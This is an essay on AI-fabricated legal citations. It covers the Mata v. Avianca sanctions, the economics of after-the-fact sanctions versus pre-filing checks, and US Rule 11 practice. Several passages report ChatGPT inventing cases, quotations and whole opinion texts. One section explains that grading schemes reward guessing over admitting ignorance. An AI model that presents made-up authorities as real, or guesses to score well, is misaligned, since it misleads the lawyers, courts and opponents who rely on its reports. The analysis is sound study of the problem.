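# Sanctions after the fact or checks beforehand: preventing errors by professionals who use AI

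## Fabricated citations and the two points at which they can be stopped

Many professionals now research and draft with generative AI, and some of them pass its errors on. Among scientists, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly 300 papers accepted at leading language-technology conferences contain at least one invented reference. Lawyers are the best-documented group, because opponents have a reason to attack a court filing and judges write down what went wrong. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions on AI-fabricated material. An institution can check the work before it takes effect (a gate), or it can penalise the professional after somebody finds the error (a sanction).

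### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, by the federal trial judge P. Kevin Castel, gives the fullest account of what Mata's lawyers did next. The case was the first of its kind in the US federal courts and the one that made the problem widely known, though Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists slightly earlier ones from Brazil and Western Australia.

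Avianca moved the case to federal court and, on 13 January 2023, asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit on claims set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about thirty years, but only in state courts. He was not admitted to the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He first prompted it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for authorities with prompts such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". It gave him summaries and excerpts of decisions, but no complete decision.

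LoDuca filed the result on 1 March 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate most of the decisions, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access. He testified, "I just never thought it could be made up."

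Castel also searched and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca's affidavit of 25 April, which Schwartz had again written, attached text for eight. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, bore the names of real appeals judges. It began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. The clerk of the appeals court to which it was attributed confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

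On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz did not acknowledge until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. After a hearing on 8 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Secondary accounts disagree on how many cases were fake. The order supports six: *Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*, all of which the lawyers admitted ChatGPT had invented. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives nine, but that matches the number of decisions Castel told LoDuca to produce, not the number that were fake. Charlotin codes the case as ten fabrications, although the text of the same entry gives "at least six". A stricter count could add *Zicherman v. Korean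 Air Lines*, the one decision LoDuca could not supply. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but in a different year, at a different citation and on a different question.

### Why a language model writes citations to cases that do not exist

A hallucination is false content that an AI system produces and presents as fact. Citations are prone to hallucination because their form is regular. A US case citation gives the names of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter (a published series of decisions), a page, a court and a year. A language model learns from a large body of text which strings are probable, so it picks up this form easily, but it can't use patterns to predict whether page 1339 of volume 925 belongs to a case called *Varghese*.

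Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this precise by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting strings into valid ones and errors. Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the share of a model's output that is wrong. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of mistakes when the same model's probabilities serve to sort an even mix of valid strings and random errors. Then

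$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings that look plausible, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Invented citations far outnumber real ones and $\delta$ is normally small after initial training, so the last two terms hardly matter. A model that cannot tell real citations from invented ones will therefore also write invented ones. For facts without any pattern, the error rate is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

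That bound does not explain everything in *Mata*. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for initial training to produce false statements about facts that recur in the data, such as references to books and articles. Much-cited court decisions are presumably facts of this kind too.

Later training and the way developers grade their models probably explain the rest. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing never scores worse. Schwartz's prompts presented a hard version of this choice between guessing and declining. Avianca argued that he had cited no existing authority for his theory. If none existed, the only accurate response to "show me more cases" was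 that there were no more.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were hallucinated in the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the best model of mid-2024 and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Even the low rates add up over a document. If errors fell independently, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one fabrication 22% of the time at the 1.23% rate, and 74% of the time at 6.57%. (Errors probably cluster, which would make the share of affected briefs smaller.)

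A fabricated citation takes the filer no effort to make. A reader who doubts it has to show that the case doesn't exist, by searching more than one database and checking whether the decision is unpublished or the page number mistyped. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers, Castel and the clerk of a different court did that work. Liu and colleagues expect the burden to grow even if error rates fall, because newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. In another case, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Avianca's lawyers never asked for their fees, so the $5,000 went to the court and the airline's side bore the cost of uncovering the fabrications.

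### Sanctions, gates and certification rules

An ex post sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes after someone finds an error. In *Mata*, for example, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty under Rule 11, the federal civil rule that treats a signature on a court paper as a promise of reasonable inquiry.

An ex ante gate checks output before anyone files it, sends it or acts on it. A hard gate blocks whatever fails the check. Ryan Walter proposes one in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026). Lawyers would upload a copy of every case they cite, and the court's e-filing system would reject any filing that was missing one. A soft gate warns users but lets them continue. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a tool that can serve as a soft gate, since it leaves the lawyer free to file. According to Hicks, it compares the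 citations in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's database and flags those it cannot find.

In *Mata*, the natural time for a check was just before the filing on 1 March 2023. The sanction came 113 days later. By then Avianca's lawyers had searched for the cited cases, Castel had issued several orders, and LoDuca had sworn to a second false document.

Some kinds of gate might still have failed. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. Castel could not settle whether Schwartz searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but either way he put the case before the court after failing to find it. A soft gate would have given him the same kind of warning he had already explained away, though a list of six missing cases might have been harder to dismiss than one.

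Walter's hard gate has a different weakness, which is that a filer can upload a fabricated opinion. Walter argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to upload, but when Castel demanded copies, Schwartz supplied text that ChatGPT had written. A system that only looked for an attached file would have stopped *Zicherman*, for which he had nothing to attach, and let *Varghese* through. The check has to run against a source that the filer does not control. It also has to compare names as well as numbers, because the citation given for *Petersen v. Iran Air* leads to a real decision, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*.

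A certification rule requires professionals to declare, when they file a document, that they disclosed any AI use or verified the citations. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who helped draft a filing must sign a statement on whether they used generative AI. If they did, each must certify that a human reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities.

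Under such a rule, the lawyer signs a statement at filing, but nobody checks it then, so a false certificate gets a brief onto the docket as easily as a true one. LoDuca's declaration under penalty of perjury was a certificate of sorts, and it did not keep the fabricated citations out of court. Raymond Brescia, a legal scholar whose work Rodriguez summarises, does class disclosure orders as ex ante measures, and the timing of the signature makes such a rule look like one.

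Courts enforce these rules by penalising breaches. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court tackles AI hallucinations with new rule* (2026) reports that Florida's new rule makes anyone who signs a court document represent that its authorities exist, and that a companion provision authorises sanctions for a false representation. The federal appeals court in Denver will require certified human verification of authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, it can respond to a breach by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, deciding the appeal or ordering payment, according to Shirley Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). A certification rule may prompt a careful lawyer to check, but courts can impose these penalties only after somebody has found the error.

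### Where the positions part

The case for sanctions depends largely on whether they change what professionals do. Castel judged $5,000 enough to deter both these lawyers and others. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped that publicity alone would "inoculate" the profession, but two years later called that assumption naive. Rodriguez also argues that penalties have failed to deter. The rising number of cases is weak evidence by itself, because the number of lawyers using AI rose too. A lawyer could also read the *Mata* order as a warning against covering up a fabricated citation more than against filing one, since Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

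The dispute over gates is partly about which errors they catch. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup can find two of them, cases that do not exist and names that do not match their citations. Finding the other three, which are wrong page references, altered quotations and real cases that do not support the point, requires the text of the opinion. The *Mata* brief also had errors of this last kind. A gate that tested only for existence would have passed all of the brief's genuine authorities, but Castel found that only one fully supported the proposition attached to it and one did so in part.

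Gates also burden honest users, because they run on every filing, including those without errors. If the database has gaps, a hard gate will block a sound brief that cites a real case missing from it. Walter thinks the burden is small because lawyers must check their citations anyway. A rival proposal in the National Law Review would make lawyers link every citation to a reputable database. Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist interviewed in Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, questions whether it would curb fake cases or just add to the load of overworked attorneys. The burden would be even heavier for pro se litigants, who represent themselves, because they generally don't subscribe to the commercial databases.

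Finally, both approaches assume that a person can check the AI's output before it takes effect. LoDuca had that chance but signed two documents without checking them. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through its own series of actions, can file, send or buy without anyone having that chance. A soft gate's warning then reaches nobody who could act on it, and a sanction falls on someone who never saw the document.

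## What economics says about acting before or after harm

Legal economists have long studied the choice between sanctions after the fact, which they call liability, and checks beforehand, which they call regulation. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it. Regulation requires them to take precautions beforehand, whether or not any harm would have followed. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, with accidents such as hotel fires and falling trees in mind. In the case of a court filing, we can treat the lawyer as the injurer and the hours spent checking citations as the precaution. The harm is the time and money that the client, the opponent and the court lose because of a bad citation.

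### Four determinants, applied to a brief

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each costs to administer. He concluded that existing law was broadly sensible because it left everyday accidents mostly to liability and directly restricted activities that seriously endangered health or the environment.

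People tend to understand their own risks better than an official does, which often favours liability over regulation. Shavell's example in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) is the chance that a tree in someone's backyard will damage a neighbour's garage, which a regulator is unlikely to know. Regulators do better when the facts are common knowledge, or so technical that it takes an expert to assess them. For a legal brief, the better approach depends on the kind of error. A clerk with a good database can check whether *Varghese* exists without knowing anything about Mata's injury. Whether a real decision supports the argument depends on the facts of the case and on the argument itself, which the lawyer knows best.

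Liability gives a person with $10,000 no financial reason to guard against losses beyond $10,000. Economists call such people judgment-proof. Most lawyers can pay a $5,000 penalty, and in *Mata* the firm was liable for it too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) lists this kind of shared liability among the standard remedies for the problem, because it falls on someone with some control over the person who cannot pay. Liability works less well for pro se litigants, who may have few assets and have no firm to share the penalty.

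Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful. According to Shavell, an insurer that can observe how careful its clients are will charge careless ones more, which preserves that incentive. If it can't observe care, it will usually sell only partial cover, so that clients still bear part of any loss. A malpractice insurer could easily find out whether a law firm runs citation-checking software, but would struggle to find out whether the partners read the cases.

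Injurers escape liability when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears only after many years, or when it is so widely spread that no single victim finds suing worthwhile. A fabricated citation is easy to trace because a lawyer has signed the filing, and the opponent has a reason to look for one. But the harm is often widely spread, and an opponent may not seek compensation for its share, as in *Mata*. If the opponent has no lawyer, perhaps nobody will look up the citations.

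When injurers are unlikely to have to pay for the harm they cause, the textbook answer is to make them pay more when they do. If they pay with probability $q$ for harm $h$, setting the payment at $h/q$ makes the expected payment equal to the harm. A lawyer who gets caught one time in ten should therefore pay ten times the harm. This only works if the lawyer has that much money, which becomes less likely as the chance of detection falls.

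Liability has one advantage in administrative cost, because a court has to act only after harm occurs, while a regulator also has to check people who would never have caused any. But each court case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

### A model in which liability is weak and regulation is crude

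Shavell's companion model turns these considerations into a calculation. Each party spends an amount $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident causing harm $h$. Parties differ in $h$, so the best level of care differs too. For each party it is the $x$ that minimises

$$x + p(x)\,h$$

Under liability alone, a party faces a suit with probability $q$ and can pay no more than its assets $y$. It therefore minimises

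$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min\{h, y\}$$

This party takes too little care unless $q$ is 1 and its assets cover the harm. Because each party knows its own $h$, more dangerous parties still take more care than less dangerous ones, at least until the harm exceeds their assets.

Under regulation alone, nobody may engage in the activity without meeting a standard. The regulator knows how $h$ varies across the population but not what it is for any one party, so it must set a single standard $s$ for all of them. It minimises

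$$s + p(s)\,E(h)$$

where $E(h)$ is the average harm. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a party posing the average risk. Parties that pose less risk than that have to do too much, and parties that pose more may do too little. Regulation does better than liability if $q$ or $y$ is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough that one standard suits nearly everyone.

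Shavell then combined the two, so that a party must meet the standard and also pay for any harm it causes. If liability is imperfect but not too weak, the combination is better than either method alone, and the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. Lowering the standard would reduce everybody's care if it were the only rule. But with liability, the more dangerous parties already take more care than the standard requires, so lowering it affects only the less dangerous ones, for whom it was too strict.

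He illustrated this with parties whose potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties also face liability, have assets of $80,000 and have a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only parties whose potential harm is below about $13,000. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and 50%, liability is too weak to add anything, so the best standard is again $86.12.

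### Three lawyers

The same reasoning applies to three lawyers who each have a brief to check. Checking costs $100 an hour, and after $x$ hours the expected harm from remaining errors is $H/(1+x)$. $H$ is $1,600 for a low-stakes brief, $3,600 for a middle-stakes brief and $6,400 for a high-stakes brief. A lawyer who bore all of the harm would minimise

$$100x + \frac{H}{1+x}$$

and would stop checking when another hour saved less than $100 of harm. That happens when $1 + x = \sqrt{H/100}$, which gives 3, 5 and 7 hours. Checking then costs $1,500, the remaining harm is $1,800, and the total is $3,300.

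Now suppose each lawyer pays for harm with probability 9/16. Each acts as if $H$ were 9/16 of its true size, so $1+x$ falls to three quarters of its best value. The lawyers check for 2, 3.5 and 5 hours. Together they save $450 on checking, but expected harm rises by $600.

A court that used a compulsory minimum instead would have to set the same number of checking hours for all three lawyers. The cost would be $300s + 11{,}600/(1+s)$, which is lowest at about 5.2 hours. This is slightly better than liability, even though the low-stakes lawyer now spends over two hours too long on checking.

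When both methods apply, liability alone leads the high-stakes lawyer to check for 5 hours. The minimum then has to suit only the other two lawyers, and the best minimum for them is about 4.1 hours.

| Rule | Low stakes | Middle stakes | High stakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hours for each | 3 | 5 | 7 | $3,300 |
| Liability alone | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | $3,450 |
| Compulsory minimum alone | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | $3,431 |
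| Both | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5 | $3,406 |

The ranking depends on how often lawyers pay. Liability alone would beat the minimum alone if they paid more than about 58% of the time. If they pay less than about 51% of the time, the best minimum returns to 5.2 hours and liability no longer affects anybody. The best minimum falls to 3 hours, and affects only the low-stakes lawyer, if they pay more than about 60% of the time. Multiplying each payment by 16/9 would produce the best hours without any minimum, if the lawyers could afford it.

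All of these totals are within 5% of the ideal and exclude the cost of running either system, so a modest difference in running costs could reverse the ranking.

The example also assumes that lawyers know how risky their drafts are. Schwartz did not, because he thought ChatGPT was a search engine. An extension of Shavell's model covers this case by dividing the harm into a part that depends on a party's own circumstances, which only that party knows, and a part that is common to everyone, which only the regulator knows. In his numerical version, the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, so parties expect $10,000. Their assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%. If the common part is actually $10,000, the best standard alongside liability is $70. If it is $20,000, parties underestimate the danger and the standard should rise to $81. If it is zero, they are already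 too careful and there should be no standard.

A court is in a similar position if it sees AI errors across thousands of filings while each lawyer sees only a few. The case for a compulsory check is then strongest while lawyers underestimate the risk. It weakens as they learn more, and it could disappear if they came to overestimate the risk. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell the parties what it knows, because the information is too complex or technical. A court can tell lawyers that ChatGPT invents cases, although the error rate of a particular model on a particular kind of question might be too complex or technical to explain.

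In these models, each harm also has a single injurer, but either Schwartz or LoDuca could have caught the errors in *Mata*. Nuno Garoupa and a co-author studied accidents that either of two parties could avoid, when neither can observe the other's cost of taking care. Care by one party makes liability less likely for both, so both take too little care. Regulation removes this problem, whether the two act at the same time or one after the other. A required check would also remove it for two lawyers who each rely on the other, because the brief would have to pass the check no matter which of them was supposed to read the cases.

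### When lawyers don't know what a court will demand

In Shavell's model, an injurer who is sued pays no matter how careful they were. Rule 11 is more lenient, because sanctions depend on whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. It resembles a negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if their care fell short of a legal standard.

A clear negligence standard is a strong incentive, since meeting it removes the liability. Suppose a court knew that 5 hours of checking was right for the middle-stakes brief and required exactly that. The lawyer could spend $500 on checking and owe nothing. Doing less would cost at least $800 in checking and expected payments, even with only a 9/16 chance of having to pay. So the lawyer would check for 5 hours, compared with 3.5 when liability does not depend on care.

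Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when injurers do not know where the court will draw the line. Their injurer minimises

$$C(x) + A(x)\,R(x)$$

$C(x)$ is the cost of taking precaution level $x$, $A(x)$ is the expected cost of accidents at that level, and $R(x)$ is the probability that a court will later judge $x$ too low. In this model every accident leads to a suit and the injurer can always pay, so any distortion comes from uncertainty about the legal standard.

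More precaution benefits the injurer in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, which Kolstad and colleagues call the injury effect, and it makes the court less likely to find fault, which they call the liability effect. Injurers undervalue the reduction in harm because they pay for harm only with probability $R(x)$. The liability effect is a private benefit because it only changes who bears the loss. The injury effect alone would produce too little care, but the liability effect gives injurers a reason to take more.

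Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain the standard is. Suppose the middle-stakes lawyer thinks a court is equally likely to demand 4 hours of checking or 6. Checking for 6 hours costs $600 and removes the risk of liability. Checking for 4 hours costs $400 plus an even chance of paying $720, or $760 on average. The lawyer will check for 6 hours, one more than is worthwhile. Now suppose the court is equally likely to demand 2 hours or 8. The average is still 5 hours, but removing the risk now takes 8 hours and costs $800, while checking for about 3.2 hours and accepting the risk costs about $750 on average. The lawyer will choose the 3.2 hours, which is less than is worthwhile.

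Kolstad and colleagues proved more generally that slight uncertainty leads to too much care and great uncertainty to too little. Injurers also take too little care if additional precaution is expensive enough, or if they expect courts to be too lenient.

In this model, a compulsory minimum always increases care, so it helps when injurers would otherwise take too little care and makes matters worse when they already take too much. Even injurers who already exceed the minimum take more care. They infer that no court will accept less than the minimum, so they think it more likely that the court will demand more care than they are taking.

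For this reason too, the minimum should be below the best level of care, and the gap can be large. Suppose the middle-stakes lawyer puts the chance that a court will demand more than $x$ hours at $e^{-x/5}$, so that the expected demand is 5 hours. With no minimum, the lawyer checks for about 4.5 hours. A minimum of 1.1 hours raises this to the best level, 5 hours. A minimum of 5 hours, which would be right without liability, would raise it to almost 7.

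These numbers depend heavily on how people revise their beliefs. Kolstad and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that an official minimum rules out lower standards and leaves the relative odds of the higher ones unchanged. They acknowledge that their results on regulation depend on this assumption. A lawyer might instead take the minimum as a sign of what courts consider sufficient, and would then have less reason to exceed it.

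For AI-assisted briefs, the legal standard is clearer for some types of error than for others. After hundreds of sanctions orders, few lawyers can doubt that courts expect them to confirm that a cited case exists. It is much less settled how closely they must read a real decision after software has summarised it. On this model, a minimum requirement would help most with that reading, but a database lookup cannot show whether a lawyer has done it.

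### Enforcement costs and court errors

The calculations so far leave out the cost of finding out whether someone took care. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argued that this cost favours liability for negligence over regulation, because a court examines an injurer's conduct only when harm has occurred.

His example is a restaurant that could install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers would cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire would cause $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers would save $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500, and an inspector who visits every restaurant spends that on each one. Under the negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers faces expected damages of $4,000, so it installs them. Only 1% of restaurants then have fires,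 so the expected cost of investigating is $5 per restaurant.

Random inspections reduce the cost difference but don't eliminate it. If the penalty for lacking sprinklers is also $100,000, a 2% chance of inspection is just enough to make a restaurant spend $2,000 on them, and the inspections cost an average of $10 per restaurant. The negligence rule is still cheaper because how often a restaurant is checked depends on its behaviour. A restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4% chance of investigation, which is enough to make it install them, and the chance then falls to 1%. An inspector has to keep visiting 2% of restaurants even when all of them comply.

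Shavell also concluded that meeting a regulation should not protect anyone from a negligence claim. Courts examine few cases, so they can examine each one thoroughly, and a court looking into a fire will consider much more than the fire code covers. He expected regulation to remain necessary where injurers cannot pay or where victims cannot prove who caused the harm.

His model assumes that courts never make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) drops that assumption. If courts sometimes penalise firms that did nothing wrong, some careful firms will give up an activity that benefits society to avoid the risk. This matters most when the activity is worth more to society than to the firm. Their example is a nuclear plant that contributes to energy independence, a benefit the owner can't charge for. A regulator can reassure such firms by classifying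 designs as safe or unsafe in advance and limiting firms' liability for the safe ones.

How far compliance should protect a firm from liability depends on the regulator's mistakes. If the regulator never classifies an unsafe design as safe, compliance should remove liability completely. If it sometimes does, compliance should still remove liability when an unsafe plant without extra precautions would be better for society than no plant. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without eliminating them, which discourages some of the unsafe plants without affecting the safe ones. On a related question, the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protects makers of medical devices from liability claims, but in 2009 that it does not protect makers of drugs.

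A lawyer who represents tenants facing eviction for low fees plausibly does work that is worth more to society than it pays. If fear of sanctions kept that lawyer from using AI, some tenants might go without help. A rule could waive or reduce the penalty for a false citation if the brief had passed an approved check. Shavell's objection to such protection would be weaker if the protection covered only the errors the check is designed to catch. A lawyer whose brief passed a check that the cited cases exist would then still be fully liable for misrepresenting one of them.

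Schwartzstein and Shleifer also found it more efficient to let a wrongly classified firm ignore the regulator's demand and face some liability than to force every firm to comply. The closest equivalent for citations is a check that blocks a filing unless the lawyer overrides it. A lawyer who cites a real decision missing from the database could file anyway and be held responsible for it later.

### Where the models fit badly

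Every model above assumes that people must spend time or money each time they take a precaution, such as working extra hours or installing a sprinkler system. A database lookup may be expensive to build, but it costs almost nothing per brief. Suppose that half of each lawyer's expected harm comes from invented cases and that a free lookup catches all of them. If the lawyers still have a 9/16 chance of paying for the remaining harm, the total cost for all three falls from $3,450 to about $2,350. Perfect liability without the lookup would have saved only $150. The lawyers also cut their own checking to about 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2 hours. That is sensible if the lookup works, but if they overestimate it, more errors could get through.

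A cheap gate also weakens Shavell's argument about enforcement costs, which assumes that a check before harm costs as much as an inquiry afterwards. If one brief in a thousand led to an inquiry costing $39,000, about the size of the New York fee award, inquiries would cost an average of $39 per brief, and a gate that cost less than that would be cheaper. The gate's cost includes the time lawyers and clerks lose when it flags a genuine case, which could easily cost more than the software.

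Another difficulty with compulsory hours is that a court cannot see whether a lawyer spent 4.1 hours checking a brief, whereas the regulator in these models can see whether a party has met the standard. The court can require the lawyer to certify the work, or it can use a gate to test the citations. A gate enforces a minimum quality of output and lets the lawyer reach it in whatever way is quickest.

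Professional sanctions fit the models no better, because they are not damages. Damages rise with the harm, so under liability, lawyers whose errors would do more harm take more care. Castel set the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* at the amount he thought sufficient to deter, without calculating it from anyone's loss. If the three lawyers are equally likely to make an error and differ only in the harm it would do, a flat penalty gives them all the same incentive, so they all check for the same number of hours. The lowest total cost a flat penalty can then achieve is $3,431, the same as with a single compulsory minimum. Judges can narrow the gap between a flat penalty and liability by ordering the lawyer to pay the opponent's costs, which vary with the damage done.

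A suspension also differs from damages because it takes away future earnings, so it can deter a lawyer who has too little money to pay a large award. The threat of suspension has no effect on a pro se litigant, who has no licence to lose.

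## The case for sanctions

Supporters of sanctions argue that lawyers had a duty to check their authorities long before generative AI existed, so courts need only enforce it. On this view, it doesn't matter how a false citation got into a brief. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati penalised two lawyers in March 2026 without deciding whether they had used AI. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. According to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of court orders from the legal AI company Vaquill AI, the appeals court in New Orleans considered a special certification rule for AI but concluded that existing rules were sufficient.

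A sanction puts the duty to prevent errors on the person who knows the document best. The lawyer knows which authorities the argument depends on and, usually, which passages came from a chatbot. In Shavell's terms, the lawyer is the injurer, who understands the risk better than an official could.

A penalty can also cover errors that a database lookup would miss. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used an AI research tool and filed briefs that cited only real cases but included three invented quotations and misdescribed two decisions.

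Lawyers who face a penalty can choose how to avoid it. A sole practitioner can read every case, while a large firm can buy software or assign a second lawyer. The rule in *Whiting* limits this choice, because a lawyer who checked every citation with flawless software but read none of the cases would still be in breach.

Finally, a judge who acts afterwards can find out who did what and set penalties to match, while a check beforehand can only pass or stop a document. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case involving eight invented decisions, the lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear. Two others, who signed the motions without reading them, paid $1,000 each.

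### How US courts impose sanctions

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry and conclude from it that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Rodriguez describes how this test developed. Until 1983 a judge had to find bad faith before imposing sanctions, and sanctions were rare. That year's amendments introduced the objective test of reasonable inquiry and required judges to sanction breaches. Critics said that this discouraged lawyers from arguing new legal theories, so in 1993 the Supreme Court made sanctions optional and added several protections.

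Under the safe harbour rule, an opponent who wants sanctions against a lawyer must send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. If the lawyer does neither and the motion succeeds, the judge can order the lawyer to pay the opponent's legal fees.

A judge can also start the process without a motion by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", that is, explain why no sanction should follow. Most AI cases have started this way. The lawyer then has no safe harbour, but under the text of the rule any money goes to the court, not the opponent. The judge can impose a monetary penalty only if they issue the order before the parties settle or drop the claims.

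Appeals courts disagree about how much fault a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer without a motion. The committee that drafted the 1993 changes wrote that judges would ordinarily act on their own for conduct "akin to a contempt of court". Most appeals courts still ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. The courts in Richmond, San Francisco and Atlanta require conduct akin to contempt. The court in New York requires subjective bad faith, partly because the lawyer has had no safe-harbour period in which to fix the mistake.

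The New York standard protected a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney. Cohen gave him three nonexistent cases, and he filed them believing that another attorney had found them. The judge thought this was at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. Under the same standard in *Mata*, Castel could penalise Schwartz and LoDuca because he found that they had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements. That helps explain why so much of his order concerns what they did after the filing.

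The sanction may go no further than needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position, no matter who starts the process. Within that limit, a judge can reprimand the lawyer, require training, impose a penalty, refer the lawyer to a disciplinary body or take other measures. A law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Federal courts have other powers when Rule 11 is not enough. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a judge can make lawyers personally pay the extra costs and fees they cause by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Courts also have an inherent power to discipline people who abuse their processes. This power extends to conduct that no rule covers, but the judge must find bad faith or something equivalent.

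Rule 11 governs trial courts, so in *Whiting*, Bush began with the appeals courts' own rule on frivolous appeals. He held that relying on invented cases made the appeal frivolous, even though real cases might have supported it. That rule allows only costs and legal fees, so he used the court's inherent power to add a penalty for each lawyer, which was $15,000 according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

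### The range of penalties

Most penalties have been much smaller. Rodriguez tabulates 41 federal orders against lawyers up to November 2025. Of these, 31 included a penalty, and the median penalty was $2,000. Eight included an award of legal fees, the largest being $85,568.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama broke with this pattern in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The firm Butler Snow was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for legal authorities on two routine points and added them to draft motions without checking. William Cranford, who had written the drafts, checked the changes for grammar and typos and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the team, let his name appear on both. The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations.

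Judge Anna Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it excludes motions about discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence. She thought the gap was unintended and relied instead on the court's inherent power, which required her to assess whether each lawyer had acted in bad faith. She found that all three had shown a disregard for the truth tantamount to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every other pending case. She considered fines too weak, partly because the state had learned of the misconduct and still wanted to keep Lunsford as its lawyer.

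Manasco released two colleagues whose names were on the papers but who had played no part in them. She also released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI errors in 2023, required permission and full checks for any use of AI, and paid for an outside investigation after the errors were discovered.

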